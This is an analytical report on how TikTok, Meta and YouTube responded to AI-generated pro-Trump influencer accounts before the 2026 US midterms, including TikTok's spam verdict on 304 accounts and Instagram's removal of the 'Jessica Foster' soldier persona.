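# How TikTok, Meta and YouTube responded to AI-generated pro-Trump influencer accounts in 2026

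## What the accounts were and how they were found

In early 2026, several hundred accounts appeared on TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and YouTube showing what looked like young, attractive supporters of President Donald Trump talking to the camera. Generative AI had created these people, including their faces and voices, and someone unseen had chosen the opinions they expressed. The accounts were posting in the months before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, which would decide whether Trump's Republican Party kept control of Congress.

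An AI avatar account is a social media account that presents an AI-generated on-screen person as real. The human or company that runs the account is its operator. The avatars' videos were organic content, meaning ordinary posts, not paid advertisements. TikTok, YouTube and Meta (the owner of Instagram and Facebook) all had rules that were relevant to such posts. An enforcement gap is the difference between what a company's rules require and what the company detects and acts on. The avatar accounts were a fair test of how wide that gap was before the vote.

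### What a viewer saw

*Hundreds of Fake Pro-Trump Avatars Emerge on Social Media* (Hsu, 2026), a New York Times investigation published on 17 April, described three TikTok videos. In one, a blonde woman films herself with a group of women at a racetrack and says, "If you support Trump, you just made a friend." A brunette says the same sentence at a stadium, and a redhead says it at a basketball court. All three videos have the same caption, including the missing space: "I'm new here and love God, America,and Trump!!"

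Any one of these, seen alone, could pass for a post by an enthusiastic newcomer. The repetition gives them away, but people scrolling through a feed rarely see enough of it to notice.

The same characters appeared under different account names, including a blonde in braids on a farm at sunset and a woman in a purple top seated in a wheelchair. Clusters of accounts shared profile pictures and sound effects, and several followed one another. Over one week in the spring, ten accounts posted nearly the same video, in which a line of women in military fatigues told anyone offended to keep scrolling and then asked for a follow, all in the same unnatural rhythm.

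Most of the avatars claimed to live in a US state, but their English was off. They called Trump their favorite "presidont" and said they were "sharing you the truth". At least 13 profiles had the same garbled line about being a proud Republican. These errors may well point to a foreign operator, but they could also appear if many people had bought or copied the same badly written template.

The avatars talked about the war in Iran, abortion and the singer Bad Bunny, and they often wore military uniforms or dressed as immigration agents. Their looks could change. The Times followed one account from early February, when its avatar was a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Over the next 37 videos the avatar changed six times, turning blond and blue-eyed along the way. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, a political scientist at Purdue University, told Hsu that some operators might be making small changes like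 these to reach particular audiences. (An operator who was simply trying out faces to see which one drew the most followers would look no different from outside.)

Much of what the accounts posted had little to do with politics. Some sold hair removal cream or tours to China. Others looked like romance scams, in which a stranger courts people online under a false identity, usually for money. Many padded their feeds with AI-made posts about sports, entertainment and religion.

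### The counts

The Times began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts on TikTok in January and by April had found at least 304 accounts sharing them, some of which had already disappeared. Researchers at Purdue's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL), which Schiff co-directs, found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. Eric Nelson, an analyst at Alethea, a company that sells protection against online threats, found nine more on YouTube.

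Both groups had some experience in this area. GRAIL's two directors had already helped build a public database of political deepfakes. *Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes it as a collection of fake videos and images, coded with descriptors from political science. Nelson investigates online deception for a living, and he told Hsu this was the first time he had seen something like it. Alethea has since described such avatars as cheap to produce and hard to flag. Its clients pay it to solve that problem, but nothing in the Times's findings contradicts the description.

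The searches found about 325 accounts in total, more than nine in ten of them on TikTok. That share isn't a reliable measure of how the avatars were distributed across platforms, because the Times was looking at TikTok and the searches elsewhere turned up small numbers that nobody presented as complete. Even for TikTok, 304 is a minimum. The search relied on spotting shared scripts and recurring faces, so the sample is probably skewed toward careless operators. Someone running a single well-made avatar with original scripts and decent English could easily have escaped detection.

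Several of the accounts had more than 35,000 followers, and some posts had passed half a million views. These are high-end figures; Hsu gives no average and warns that bots may have inflated the engagement. But researchers concluded from the comments under the videos that many users took the avatars for real people.

The accounts were also very cheap to run. Each post probably cost between $1 and $3 to generate, according to Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, a startup that runs phone-powered bot farms and fills them with synthetic influencers. Lakhani sells this service and so has a reason to make it sound affordable, but is also in a position to know the price. At that rate, the shape-shifting brunette's 37 videos cost between $37 and $111. If all 304 TikTok accounts had posted as much (there is no evidence that they did), their roughly 11,000 videos would have cost between $11,000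 and $34,000, excluding phones, accounts and labor. Both a small business and a government could afford that, so we can infer almost nothing about who paid for the effort from its size.

### Who was behind them

Nobody has publicly established who ran the accounts. The experts who spoke to the Times thought they could be the work of a hired content farm, a foreign influence operation or someone running an experiment, and that it would be difficult to tell which. There may also have been more than one operator. Accounts with the same faces and scripts could share an owner or a supplier, or could just be copying whatever works.

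In a later investigation, *Pundit by Prompt*, written for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and channels that used AI personas or deepfakes to comment on world affairs. These accounts repeatedly showed an anti-Western and pro-China slant and did not focus on Trump. Although one persona appeared on 154 channels, Sadek and Turner, like earlier investigators, could neither identify the operators nor confirm that the accounts belonged to one network.

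Zach Parkinson, the Republican National Committee's communications director, told Hsu that the committee was not involved with the pro-Trump avatars, but that Republican campaigns should use every tool they could, including AI. No evidence contradicts his denial, but it covers only the committee, not individual campaigns, donors or contractors. Lakhani said that Democrats, Republicans and foreign parties had all approached Doublespeed for political work, and that the company had turned them down but plenty of competitors were accepting such contracts.

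In May, the news agency AFP examined the motives behind the accounts in an article that The Star in Malaysia ran as *Fervent and fake*. It reported more evidence that people were making money from them. One pro-Trump avatar's Instagram profile sent visitors to a website selling MAGA-themed artwork (MAGA is Trump's slogan, "Make America Great Again") for up to $500 apiece. Daniel Schiff, GRAIL's other co-director, told AFP that many of the accounts had commercial goals and were "using politics as a means rather than an end". The article did not give a new count of the accounts or name any operators.

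Others put more weight on the politics. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches people what AI can do, told Hsu that the operators were trying to create an illusion of consensus. The two readings can be reconciled, because an operator who cares only about selling prints still fills people's feeds with invented Trump voters. But the motive matters a great deal in determining which of a platform's rules the account has broken.

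Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network, which fits Nelson's remark that this was something new. But the Times had set out to track pro-Trump posts, and it didn't report how hard anyone looked for a left-leaning network, or on which platforms. A search based on one side's slogans is bound to be better at finding that side's accounts.

AI-made content aimed at Trump's opponents also existed, but the known examples differed from the pro-Trump accounts. AFP pointed to a Facebook page that showed the president riding a tricycle down a street full of garbage and fleeing a mob with swords. This was mockery, and hardly anyone would mistake it for the testimony of a real voter. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, found a closer match on two YouTube channels, where a deepfake of Jack Smith, the former special counsel who prosecuted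 Trump, warned of legal trouble ahead for Trump and his allies. The videos drew more than a million views. They don't refute the Times's finding, because they used a real man's face while the pro-Trump accounts used invented ones, but they do suggest that someone had noticed an audience for such content among Trump's opponents.

### On what grounds a platform can act

Praising a president doesn't break any platform's rules, and Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy expressly applies regardless of content or ideology. A platform therefore needs some other ground to act against an avatar account. The three main grounds are that the account is spam, that it belongs to a covert influence operation, or that it fails to disclose that its content is AI-generated.

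Spam policies prohibit deceptive or mass-produced posting meant to gain views, followers or money. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), a filing with the state's attorney general, reproduces the company's guidelines as of 1 April. Its spam rules ban trading in followers and using automation to run many accounts or send repetitive content. A rule on the same list bans pretending to be a fake person to mislead people, which comes close to describing the avatars. YouTube's *Spam Policy*, as of July 2026, explicitly prohibits using AI to mass-produce similar videos with minimal changes, and it covers coordinated networks of channels as well as single ones.

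A covert influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway public debate while hiding who is behind it. For a real example from the same midterms, Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation of Russian operators who used bots to inflate the view counts of fictitious posts, while AI-made clips of film stars and musicians attacking Democrats spread on X. Pegum's *How TikTok counters deceptive behaviour* (2024), written for the company, describes TikTok's three-part test for such operations. Investigators look for evidence that accounts are coordinating, that they are misleading users or TikTok's systems (for example, about their location or with fake personas), and that they are trying to manipulate public debate. People who exploit an election for profit don't count as covert influence operators unless they meet those criteria,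 although TikTok still bans what they do under its other rules.

Pegum adds that fakery outsiders can see is usually not an influence operation, because real operations work hard to hide the links between their accounts. By that reasoning, the avatars' copied captions and misspelled profiles suggest spam. This seems reasonable as a rule of thumb, but it is weaker as evidence about any particular network, since a political client who hired the cheapest contractor would get the same flaws.

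Meta calls these operations coordinated inauthentic behavior. Its current definition requires a sophisticated network in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. Meta has dropped an earlier requirement that the operators "primarily seek to manipulate public debate". Under the written definition, a network could therefore now qualify without proof of a political purpose, whereas TikTok's definition requires one.

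The remaining ground, undisclosed AI, concerns the post more than the people behind it. An AI label is a platform's notice that a post was made or edited with AI. The platform may add the label because the uploader declared the use of AI, which is called self-disclosure, or because the platform detected it. Content Credentials (also known as C2PA), an industry standard for attaching a signed record of a file's origin, can help platforms with detection. TikTok requires creators to label realistic-looking AI people and scenes. YouTube has a similar requirement, and Meta told the Times that it penalizes users who fail to disclose photorealistic AI content. None of the accounts the Times reviewed identified themselves as AI-generated.

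Platforms can respond to a violation with measures of increasing severity. The mildest is to add the missing label. A platform can also reduce the account's reach, which on TikTok means keeping videos out of the For You feed (the stream of recommended videos that most people watch) or making them harder to find in search. It can also cut off the account's income. YouTube, for example, denies advertising money to AI content made from generic templates with nothing of the creator's own in it, though the channel can stay up. The most severe response is to remove the account, which YouTube calls "termination".

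An invented account can show how much the choice of ground matters. Its avatar, Kelsey from Ohio, sits in a pickup truck and praises Trump four times a day. Her videos have no AI label, and her profile links to a shop that sells caps.

A missing AI label is the easiest violation to prove. A single video is enough if the file records the software that made it or the image contains a visible error, such as a dashboard flag that blends into the windshield. The moderator doesn't need to know who runs the account or whether there are others like it. But the remedy may be minor. TikTok can remove, restrict or label the video, depending on the harm it might cause, and if it only adds a label, Kelsey's account can keep posting.

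A moderator can find very little evidence of spam in a single video. Stronger evidence comes from patterns, such as forty other accounts reading Kelsey's script, uploads at machine-like intervals, and a block of purchased followers. Her opinions and the operator's nationality are irrelevant. If the operator turns out to be a retired man in Dayton who writes every script himself, runs no other accounts and labels every video, the spam case is weak.

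An influence operation is even harder to prove. If all forty accounts logged in from one rack of phones in another country, that would be strong evidence of coordination and deception. But TikTok's test also requires that the operator was trying to manipulate public debate, and the cap shop suggests the operator wanted to sell caps. A contract with a political client, or a list of talking points from a government office, would strongly suggest a political aim instead. Neither would show up in the videos, and the platform might never see them.

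Kelsey's forty accounts could break all three sets of rules at once, which would give the company some choice over which violation to name. The choice matters because Meta undertakes to publish its findings on coordinated inauthentic behavior whenever possible, and TikTok watches for influence networks trying to return after it has removed them. Pegum reported that by early December 2024, TikTok had broken up more than 40 new networks that year and removed over 70,000 accounts under its influence-operation rules, including tens of thousands that were trying to return. Neither company makes the same promise to report publicly on each network it removes for ordinary spam.

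A reporter can collect scripts, captions and recurring faces from TikTok, which is enough to make a decent case for spam or undisclosed AI. Only the company, if anyone, can see the devices, log-in locations and payments behind the accounts. The Times therefore could not independently test TikTok's report that it had found spammers and no influence operation among the 304 accounts.

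## TikTok's review of the 304 accounts

When the Times asked about the 304 accounts, TikTok said it had carefully reviewed them and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". In the statement, which Hsu reported on 17 April, TikTok described the people behind the accounts as spammers trying to mine engagement, which it called "an unfortunate regular occurrence across phones and social media". It said it was removing the accounts.

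Hsu reports nothing from TikTok about how many people ran the accounts, which countries they worked from or what the reviewers had looked at.

### Whether the accounts came down

Nobody seems to have later checked the removals. Some of the 304 accounts had disappeared before the article ran, but their operators may have deleted them, and TikTok does not appear to have announced that it finished the removals. In its California filing, TikTok promises to tell users when it removes their accounts and to explain why, so the operators presumably got an explanation, but the public did not.

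On 11 May, more than three weeks after TikTok's statement, The Star ran an AFP article that still described avatars of the same kind on TikTok. One wore a red MAGA hat and promised "a new follower from Texas" to anyone who commented that they had voted for Trump. Another video showed a teenage girl on a beach, with text calling Trump the future of America. AFP didn't report when these videos went up or whether they came from accounts on the Times's list. They could have come from listed accounts that TikTok hadn't removed, new accounts that replaced removed ones, or accounts the Times had never found. In the last two cases, TikTok could still have done what it promised. Despite TikTok's verdict, AFP said it was unclear whether the accounts belonged to a coordinated influence operation.

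The company's enforcement totals don't help. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data*, relayed figures for April to June, the quarter in which the 304 accounts should have gone. TikTok's US operation removed 14.6 million fake accounts in those three months and blocked the creation of another 64.8 million spam accounts. At that rate it removes 304 accounts in less than three minutes. The whole Times sample could have stayed up or come down without any visible effect on the total. (The same arithmetic does make it easy to believe that TikTok sees this sort of thing regularly.)

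### What the two rules require

TikTok's guidelines cover spam and covert influence operations under one heading, "Deceptive Behaviors and Fake Engagement", and list the same penalties for both. TikTok can ban an account, ban other accounts that the same person opens, or restrict what the account can post and where it appears. It could therefore remove the avatars under either rule.

Evidence of spam comes from how accounts behave. TikTok's guidelines prohibit automation, follower-trading and posting large amounts of irrelevant material. They treat tricks that inflate engagement, such as "like-for-like" promises and false incentives for following, less severely: TikTok keeps videos that use them out of the For You feed but doesn't necessarily remove them.

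TikTok has tools suited to finding such behavior. According to the filing, its automated systems check videos before they go up, examine how people operate their accounts, and find near-copies of material that TikTok has already judged to break a rule. Human moderators may review videos again if they get many views. Yet a newspaper was still able to find hundreds of accounts, some with posts above half a million views. One possible reason is that the near-copy detector needs a first violation to match against. If no moderator marks "you just made a friend" as spam, the detector won't flag other videos that repeat the line.

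A covert influence operation is harder to establish because the guidelines require that the accounts "try to strategically influence public discussion", as well as coordinate and deceive. But the guidelines' examples are broad. They include "Accounts coordinating secretly to promote a candidate or political issue" and deceptive attempts to influence politics, such as by hiding an account's real identity or intent.

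Neither example requires a foreign government. The Day's *TikTok says it removed an influence campaign originating in China* (2024) noted that most of the operations TikTok had reported disrupting by May 2024 came from the same country as their audience. Even if TikTok had traced every avatar to an office in Florida, the accounts could still have been part of an influence operation.

The example about secret coordination, read literally, fits the avatars fairly well. Many of the accounts were visibly linked, none disclosed who was behind them, and they promoted a president and his positions. Trump wasn't on the ballot in 2026, but "political issue" is a broad phrase. TikTok could reply that the example only illustrates the definition, which still requires an attempt to influence public discussion, and that someone who praises Trump to gain followers isn't attempting that. Pegum's account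 of the policy favors TikTok's reading, because it doesn't count people who merely exploit an election for profit as influence operators. Both readings are defensible, and the choice between them depends on the operator's purpose.

### How well the spam verdict holds up

The best evidence for TikTok's verdict is that the avatars mostly asked for followers. One caption read "Follow me first if like my live", apparently referring to a livestream, where TikTok viewers can send gifts. The woman from Texas offered to follow people back. None of the examples that the Times and AFP quoted includes an appeal to vote. They resemble the engagement tricks in TikTok's own guidelines, with patriotic imagery added. The hair removal cream and tours to China are also consistent with the verdict.

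TikTok has also applied the more serious label before, when it found grounds to. According to the South China Morning Post's *TikTok shuts down ‘covert influence networks’ targeting Philippines midterm elections*, the company shut down three such networks around the 2025 Philippine midterms and said their fake accounts amplified "narratives favouring certain politicians". It also removed more than a million fake or spam accounts. So, at least in the Philippines, TikTok doesn't automatically treat fake political supporters as spam.

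TikTok also did well in a test by the NATO StratCom COE, a research center on strategic communications. The center bought fake comments and counted how many arrived. None arrived on TikTok, while ad posts on Instagram received 340% of the expected number within 72 hours. The center also found that TikTok was the only platform to publish detailed information on influence operations during the period it studied. But a company that is good at blocking bought comments can still be poor at spotting accounts of invented people.

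The Times, however, found signs that the accounts were linked. The identical captions are the weakest evidence, since operators can copy or buy a script. The recurring characters are somewhat stronger evidence. A stranger could repost a video of the woman in the wheelchair, but putting her in new videos takes at least a still image and some effort. Mutual follows may well arise between operators who have never met, because avatars of this kind were offering to follow strangers back. Otherwise, they would look like the best evidence of a common owner, since a copycat gains little by following the original.

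Together, these links make it likely that at least some of the clusters had a single operator each. But a spammer running forty accounts to sell face cream would also reuse scripts and faces and have the accounts follow one another, so the links are almost no help in deciding whether the accounts were spam or propaganda. They would have undermined TikTok's position if it had claimed that the accounts were unrelated.

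TikTok's claim of "zero indication" is hard to accept at face value, because two elements of its own definition, coordination and deception, were visible to anyone who read the Times article. The claim can be right only if the operators weren't trying to influence public discussion, and TikTok's private evidence is weaker on that point than on the other two. Log-in records can't directly show a motive, but a commercial one would be much more likely if they showed that the phones behind the avatars also ran accounts about football, prayer and wellness supplements. TikTok may well have seen something like this, but it hasn't said so.

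Even proof of a commercial motive would not rule out a political client. A client seeking votes could pay a contractor for every thousand views. The contractor would be working for the money, and the phones and log-ins would all belong to the contractor. This arrangement would also break TikTok's ban on paid political content. Lakhani told the Times that plenty of companies accept political contracts, which makes the scenario plausible, but nobody has shown that such a contract lay behind these accounts.

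When TikTok concludes that accounts belong to an influence operation, it publishes some evidence. Its enforcement report for the last quarter of 2023, for instance, described a network that operated from Venezuela and Panama and used inauthentic accounts to target a Panamanian audience. This is little detail by academic standards, but researchers can compare it with other findings. TikTok offered no such description of the 304 accounts, which it decided were not an influence operation, so outsiders can't examine its reasoning. Before an election, missing an influence operation is probably a worse error than wrongly reporting one, because TikTok could leave the rest of a political network running.

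TikTok's conclusion that the accounts were spam is probably right for most of them. The pleas for followers, the merchandise and the sloppiness all support this, as does Daniel Schiff's view that many of the accounts had commercial goals. But TikTok gave a single explanation for 304 accounts in several clusters, and it may not fit them all. A reviewer who sees the same pattern in the first two hundred accounts could easily miss a dozen run by someone else.

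A profile with 35,000 Trump-supporting followers is worth something to a buyer, whatever its creator intended. TikTok found that six accounts in a network from Kazakhstan had nearly 493,000 followers between them, according to *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (roughly, "A million banned bots a day, and no use at all"; Antipov, 2026). The operators took pages that were already popular and used them to post criticism of US foreign policy. An account can be spam in April and part of an influence operation in October, so there is good reason to finish the removals under way.

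### The avatar that Trump reposted

One of the accounts was more political than the rest. Its avatar, a platinum blonde, first appeared on TikTok on 15 January in two posts, speaking with a heavy foreign accent. The next day it spoke with an American accent. By April the account had more than 51,000 followers, and Trump had posted one of its videos on his platform, Truth Social. In that video, the avatar made unfounded corruption allegations against Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California.

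The accent doesn't prove that the operator was foreign. An AI voice has whatever accent its user picks or forgets to change, so the first two posts may only show someone getting used to the software. The correction is more informative because it shows that whoever ran the account wanted the avatar to pass for an American and quickly noticed that she didn't. Both a foreign government and someone hoping to sell caps to Americans would want that.

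The Newsom video is harder to fit into TikTok's account of spammers seeking engagement. An avatar who says that Trump supporters have made a friend is asking for a follow, but this one makes a political attack by accusing a named Democrat of corruption, and viewers may remember the accusation long after they forget who made it. Still, outrage attracts followers at least as well as friendliness does, and an operator with no political motive could have learned that by trying both.

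TikTok may have had another ground for acting against this video, regardless of the operator's motive. Its guidelines prohibit AI-generated content that misleads people about a matter of public importance, such as a public figure "being degraded, harassed, or linked to criminal behavior". An unfounded corruption allegation seems to qualify. But the example may be aimed at fake footage of the public figure, and this video showed an invented commentator talking about a real politician. TikTok's statement, as the Times reported it, was about the accounts as a group and didn't address this video.

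The repost also limited what any removal could achieve, because TikTok can close the account but has no control over the copy the president shared with his followers on Truth Social. Nobody has reported how many of the avatar's 51,000 TikTok followers arrived before the repost.

It is not known whether TikTok removed the account. The Times wrote about its following in the present tense on 17 April, which suggests that it was still up while TikTok was removing the others. Hsu's text doesn't name the account, so readers can't easily look it up, and no follow-up seems to have appeared. This is a pity, because TikTok could easily have used a prominent account with a presidential repost to show what it had done.

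### Who moderates TikTok in the United States

The accounts were reviewed by a new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture, which became the provider of TikTok in the United States on 22 January 2026. A 2024 law had required ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app's US operations or see the app banned, and Trump signed an executive order on 25 September 2025 clearing the way for a deal.

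In its founding press release, TikTok USDS Joint Venture says it is majority American-owned and has "decision-making authority for trust and safety policies and content moderation". The investment firm Silver Lake, the software company Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each hold 15%, and ByteDance keeps 19.9%. Adam Presser, a former TikTok executive, runs the venture, and TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on its seven-member board. TikTok's global business still handles advertising, marketing and e-commerce in the United States, as well as the technical work that keeps the American app connected to TikTok in other countries.

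The platinum blonde avatar got an American accent six days before the handover, and the Times began its tracking the same month, so the first avatars went up under the old company. By April, when TikTok answered the Times, the venture was responsible for moderation for American users. Hsu attributes the statement only to "TikTok", but the decision on the 304 accounts was presumably the venture's. The press release is less clear about who is responsible for accounts that are opened abroad and aimed at Americans, which may include many of the avatars.

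The venture kept the old company's guidelines, and confirmed in its 1 April filing that they hadn't changed since the previous report. As of the end of May, Pitt Cyber's *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a University of Pittsburgh project that logs platforms' policy changes, listed a TikTok guideline update in August 2025 but nothing about TikTok after the January deal. TikTok's review of the 304 accounts was therefore a test of how the new management enforced the old company's rules.

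It remains uncertain how independent that enforcement is. In a letter to Presser on 29 May, the Democratic senator Edward Markey (2026) complained that the venture had disclosed little in its first four months. His main worry was that ByteDance, which licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, could still shape what Americans see. He also asked whether ByteDance licenses any content-moderation functions to the venture, and who designs and trains the models involved. If ByteDance supplies the software that flags spam, part of the venture's authority over moderation would be deciding how to act on ByteDance's results. Markey asked for answers by 18 June.

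TikTok's American venture exists because of a deal that Trump approved, and its reviewers had to decide whether hundreds of fake Trump supporters amounted to political manipulation. No evidence suggests that the deal affected their decision. If TikTok removed the accounts as spam, that would have hurt the avatars as much as removing them for political manipulation. Still, the venture didn't show its evidence, though the deal gave it more reason to do so than most companies have.

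### The July detection test

Three months after the Times article, TikTok announced a measure that might have been designed with the avatars in mind, although it didn't mention them. On 14 July, Southern (2026) reported in *TikTok Targets AI-Generated Spam Accounts In High-Risk Topics* that the company would test new detection for accounts posting AI-generated spam about politics, financial advice and medicine. The text of the announcement, in ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee*, is more cautious, saying that TikTok would be "testing improvements to their detection systems" in the coming weeks for accounts "dedicated to" such spam.

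TikTok promised only to run a test, and it did not give a start date, set a target or commit to publishing the outcome. Looking for accounts "dedicated" to political spam could also miss those that post about other subjects, as many avatar accounts already did. An operator who learned of this criterion could add more posts about football to avoid detection.

To support the announcement, TikTok said it had removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026. Antipov calculates that this is about 960,000 a day and points out that "fake accounts" aren't the same as bots, since people run some of them by hand. His main objection is that the total doesn't show how many users saw the accounts' posts before TikTok acted, how long the accounts lasted, or whether their operators came back. Most of the 86 million may be crude spam that software catches quickly, while a few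 dozen carefully made accounts may build an audience for months. The avatars fell somewhere between the two, since they were crude enough for reporters to spot but lasted long enough to gather tens of thousands of followers.

Most of those 86 million removals were probably outside the United States. The US venture reported 14.6 million removals for the following quarter, which Hutchinson describes as part of a significant increase over its earlier figures, so its January to March total must have been lower. Even if the 86 million includes American accounts, they can't make up more than about a sixth of it.

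TikTok's announcement of the test doesn't mention the United States or the joint venture. Antipov took the 86 million figure from a version of the announcement in TikTok's Canadian newsroom. Because the venture makes its own moderation decisions, a test by TikTok's global business wouldn't automatically reach American users. It might have reached them through shared software or a separate decision by the venture, but TikTok hasn't publicly confirmed that the test covered the United States, which has midterms in 2026.

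The venture announced its own election plans on 5 October, four weeks before the vote. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists an Election Mission Control Center to coordinate investigations, more monitoring of coordinated influence operations and misleading AI-generated content, and extra protection for elected officials' accounts. The plans were broader than the July test and clearly applied to Americans, but they came late for accounts that had been gaining followers since January.

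TikTok does not appear to have published any results from the July test. The venture's most recent enforcement figures, published in late October, stop at 30 June, before the test began. Its first report, published in July, covered January to March, so if it keeps to the same schedule, the figures for July to September will come out around January 2027. American voters could not know by 3 November whether the new detection worked or whether it had been switched on for them.

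A Canadian case gives a rough idea of what was still getting through. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026), published on 12 November by the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, describes at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that pushed divisive political videos about the US–Canada trade war to Canadians. The operators, almost certainly based outside North America, used real influencers' faces, added AI voices and altered the lips to match scripts that were often also written by AI. Since 7 August, the network had posted 3,201 videos and drawn 22.1 million views, or about 6,900 per video.

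Those dates fall after TikTok had said the test would begin, and the videos were AI-made and political. But the network is an imperfect measure of how well the new detection worked. Some of the accounts and views were on Instagram, the test may have started late or on a small scale, and Steel would have found little trace of any networks the test caught early.

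## The "Jessica Foster" soldier account on Instagram

Meta's best-known case was the Instagram account @jessicaa.foster, which had about twenty times as many followers as the TikTok avatar whose video Trump reposted. It showed a fictional soldier, a blonde woman in US Army uniform who adored the president and seemed to follow him everywhere.

According to The Daily Beast, the avatar stood before a misdrawn American flag in the first post and asked any "straight guy that like a American army girl" to leave a heart. Over the winter the operator published more than 50 photos and videos. The posts showed Foster receiving red roses from Trump in the Oval Office on Valentine's Day, taking selfies with him and Vladimir Putin, and helping to invade Greenland. In one caption, she told Volodymyr Zelensky to wear a suit next time. Her bio linked to a page selling pictures of feet on OnlyFans, a subscription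 site known mainly for adult content. The Instagram account did not disclose that she was AI-generated.

Sources disagree about when the account started. The Fast Company article *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of is an AI* (Diaz, 2026) dates its launch to 14 December 2025. *Incident 1422* (2026), in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms involving AI, gives 27 November because some reports placed the first post on Thanksgiving. The Daily Beast also reported posts from the account in November. The earlier date seems more likely, since an account can't launch after its first post.

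The follower counts differ less. Net Influencer's *AI Influencer Jessica Foster Draws Nearly 1M Instagram Followers* puts the figure just under a million, while Diaz and La Sicilia's *The rise and fall of the patriotic "soldieress" star* (2026) puts it just over. The difference could be due to rounding or to when each writer checked. The number of likes is less certain. The Daily Beast reported hundreds of thousands for each photo, but the Indian broadcaster NDTV, citing the Washington Post, said only that some had passed 30,000.

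### From the first warnings to the removal

Diaz came across Foster in the Spanish sports press, which had run a fake picture of her at a White House reception for Lionel Messi's soccer team, Inter Miami. A reporter at Indicator then contacted Meta directly about the account (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026, *Briefing*).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Spanish outlets, including Telecinco, report that Foster is AI-generated |
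| 11 March | Fast Company publishes Diaz's article |
| About 12 March | The Daily Beast lists more of the account's mistakes |
| By 13 March | Silverman sends Meta ten accounts, including Foster's, and Meta says it will review them |
| 18 March | After questions from journalists, the operator posts a new picture of Foster on a ship |
| 19 March | Instagram removes the account |
| 20 March | The Washington Post publishes its investigation |

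The account therefore stayed up for eight days after the Fast Company article. It probably stayed up for closer to two weeks after the Spanish coverage, because Diaz wrote on 11 March that he had first heard of Foster the week before. Military veterans and users of the conservative forum Free Republic had also spotted errors in the pictures, though Diaz doesn't date their comments.

For at least six of those days, Meta had the account's name from a reporter and had promised to look at the account. It had also dealt with similar accounts before. In late February, Indicator's *How AI generated influencers exploit celebrities to sell synthetic nudes* exposed half a dozen synthetic women whose accounts used pictures of them with film stars and athletes to attract followers, then sold those followers explicit pictures. Meta removed the accounts that had posted celebrity photos but left up many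 other synthetic influencers that had no AI label.

La Sicilia infers from the order of events that press attention helped bring Foster down. This is plausible, but a review that began on 13 March could also have ended on 19 March without anyone's help. A similar case in April makes the press explanation more convincing. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, identified at least 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly posted AI videos of American troops. Their videos had 29.6 million views. After PolitiFact asked the three companies about the accounts, they disappeared. (Reporters rarely hear about the accounts that a platform catches by itself, so cases like these make enforcement look more dependent on the press than it is.)

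### The reason Meta gave

Meta confirmed that Instagram had removed the account for violating its policies, according to Politis' *AI-Generated ‘MAGA Soldier’ Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*, a Cypriot summary of the Post's investigation. Meta doesn't seem to have said publicly which ones. La Sicilia suggests the account broke the rules on deceptive and inauthentic behavior, but that is the newspaper's own interpretation.

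Meta was just as vague about the crying-soldier accounts. Facebook's spokesperson said only that the accounts had violated its policies and that the pages weren't earning money through Facebook. TikTok, by contrast, told PolitiFact that it prohibits misleading AI content about matters of public importance, and YouTube cited its spam policy.

Meta has been more specific in another case. Indicator's *This network of AI thirst traps repeatedly promoted a gambling website* found 23 Instagram accounts whose AI-generated models wore a betting company's logo. Instagram removed 21 of them, and Meta said they had broken its Authentic Identity Representation policy, which prohibits "identity misrepresentation to mislead or deceive others". The Foster account fits that description well, because its operator used a false job, a false rank and a false acquaintance with the president to win followers and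 sell subscriptions.

Without knowing why Meta removed the Foster account, it is harder to predict what the company will do next. If the reason was misrepresenting an identity, every unlabeled avatar that claims to be a Trump voter from Texas is at risk of removal. If the reason was the link to an adult site, an operator could keep using the soldier persona after removing the link.

### How OnlyFans, Fanvue and Instagram handled the same persona

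OnlyFans requires every account to belong to a human who has proved their identity. Passionfruit's *The Ins and Outs of Using AI on Onlyfans Without Being Banned* says AI images must also clearly feature that verified creator and have a label such as "#ai". An account for an invented soldier should fail these requirements immediately.

The operator seems to have found a way around this. When Silverman asked OnlyFans whether it knew about the synthetic images, a spokesperson said the account belonged to an ID-verified creator. Silverman subscribed and found photos that appeared to show a real woman hiding her face. If she was the verified creator, the page may have complied with the AI rule, since real photos don't need an AI label. The AI-generated face was on Instagram, where it attracted customers.

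OnlyFans, which insists that creators be real people, first vouched for the account. According to NDTV, it later told the Post that it had removed the linked page because the creator had not been verified. The two statements could be reconciled if OnlyFans checked again and found a problem with the ID, or if the operator had switched to another page by then, but the company does not appear to have explained the change.

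The operator later sent followers to Fanvue, a competitor that, according to Politis, accepts AI-generated models as long as they are labeled "generated or enhanced". Fanvue therefore allows a fictional person like Foster, provided that customers can find out she isn't real before they pay. However, Indicator found in its February investigation that operators appeared to have manipulated their Fanvue bios to partly conceal the disclosure.

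Instagram did not require proof of identity or, in practice, an AI label. Meta had a disclosure rule for realistic AI content, but Foster's operator ignored it for more than three months. Diaz noted that Meta requires AI disclosure in paid political ads, a rule that did not cover Foster's unpaid posts. He thought outside fact-checkers covered unpaid posts, but Meta had ended its US fact-checking program in 2025, so American viewers no longer had that protection.

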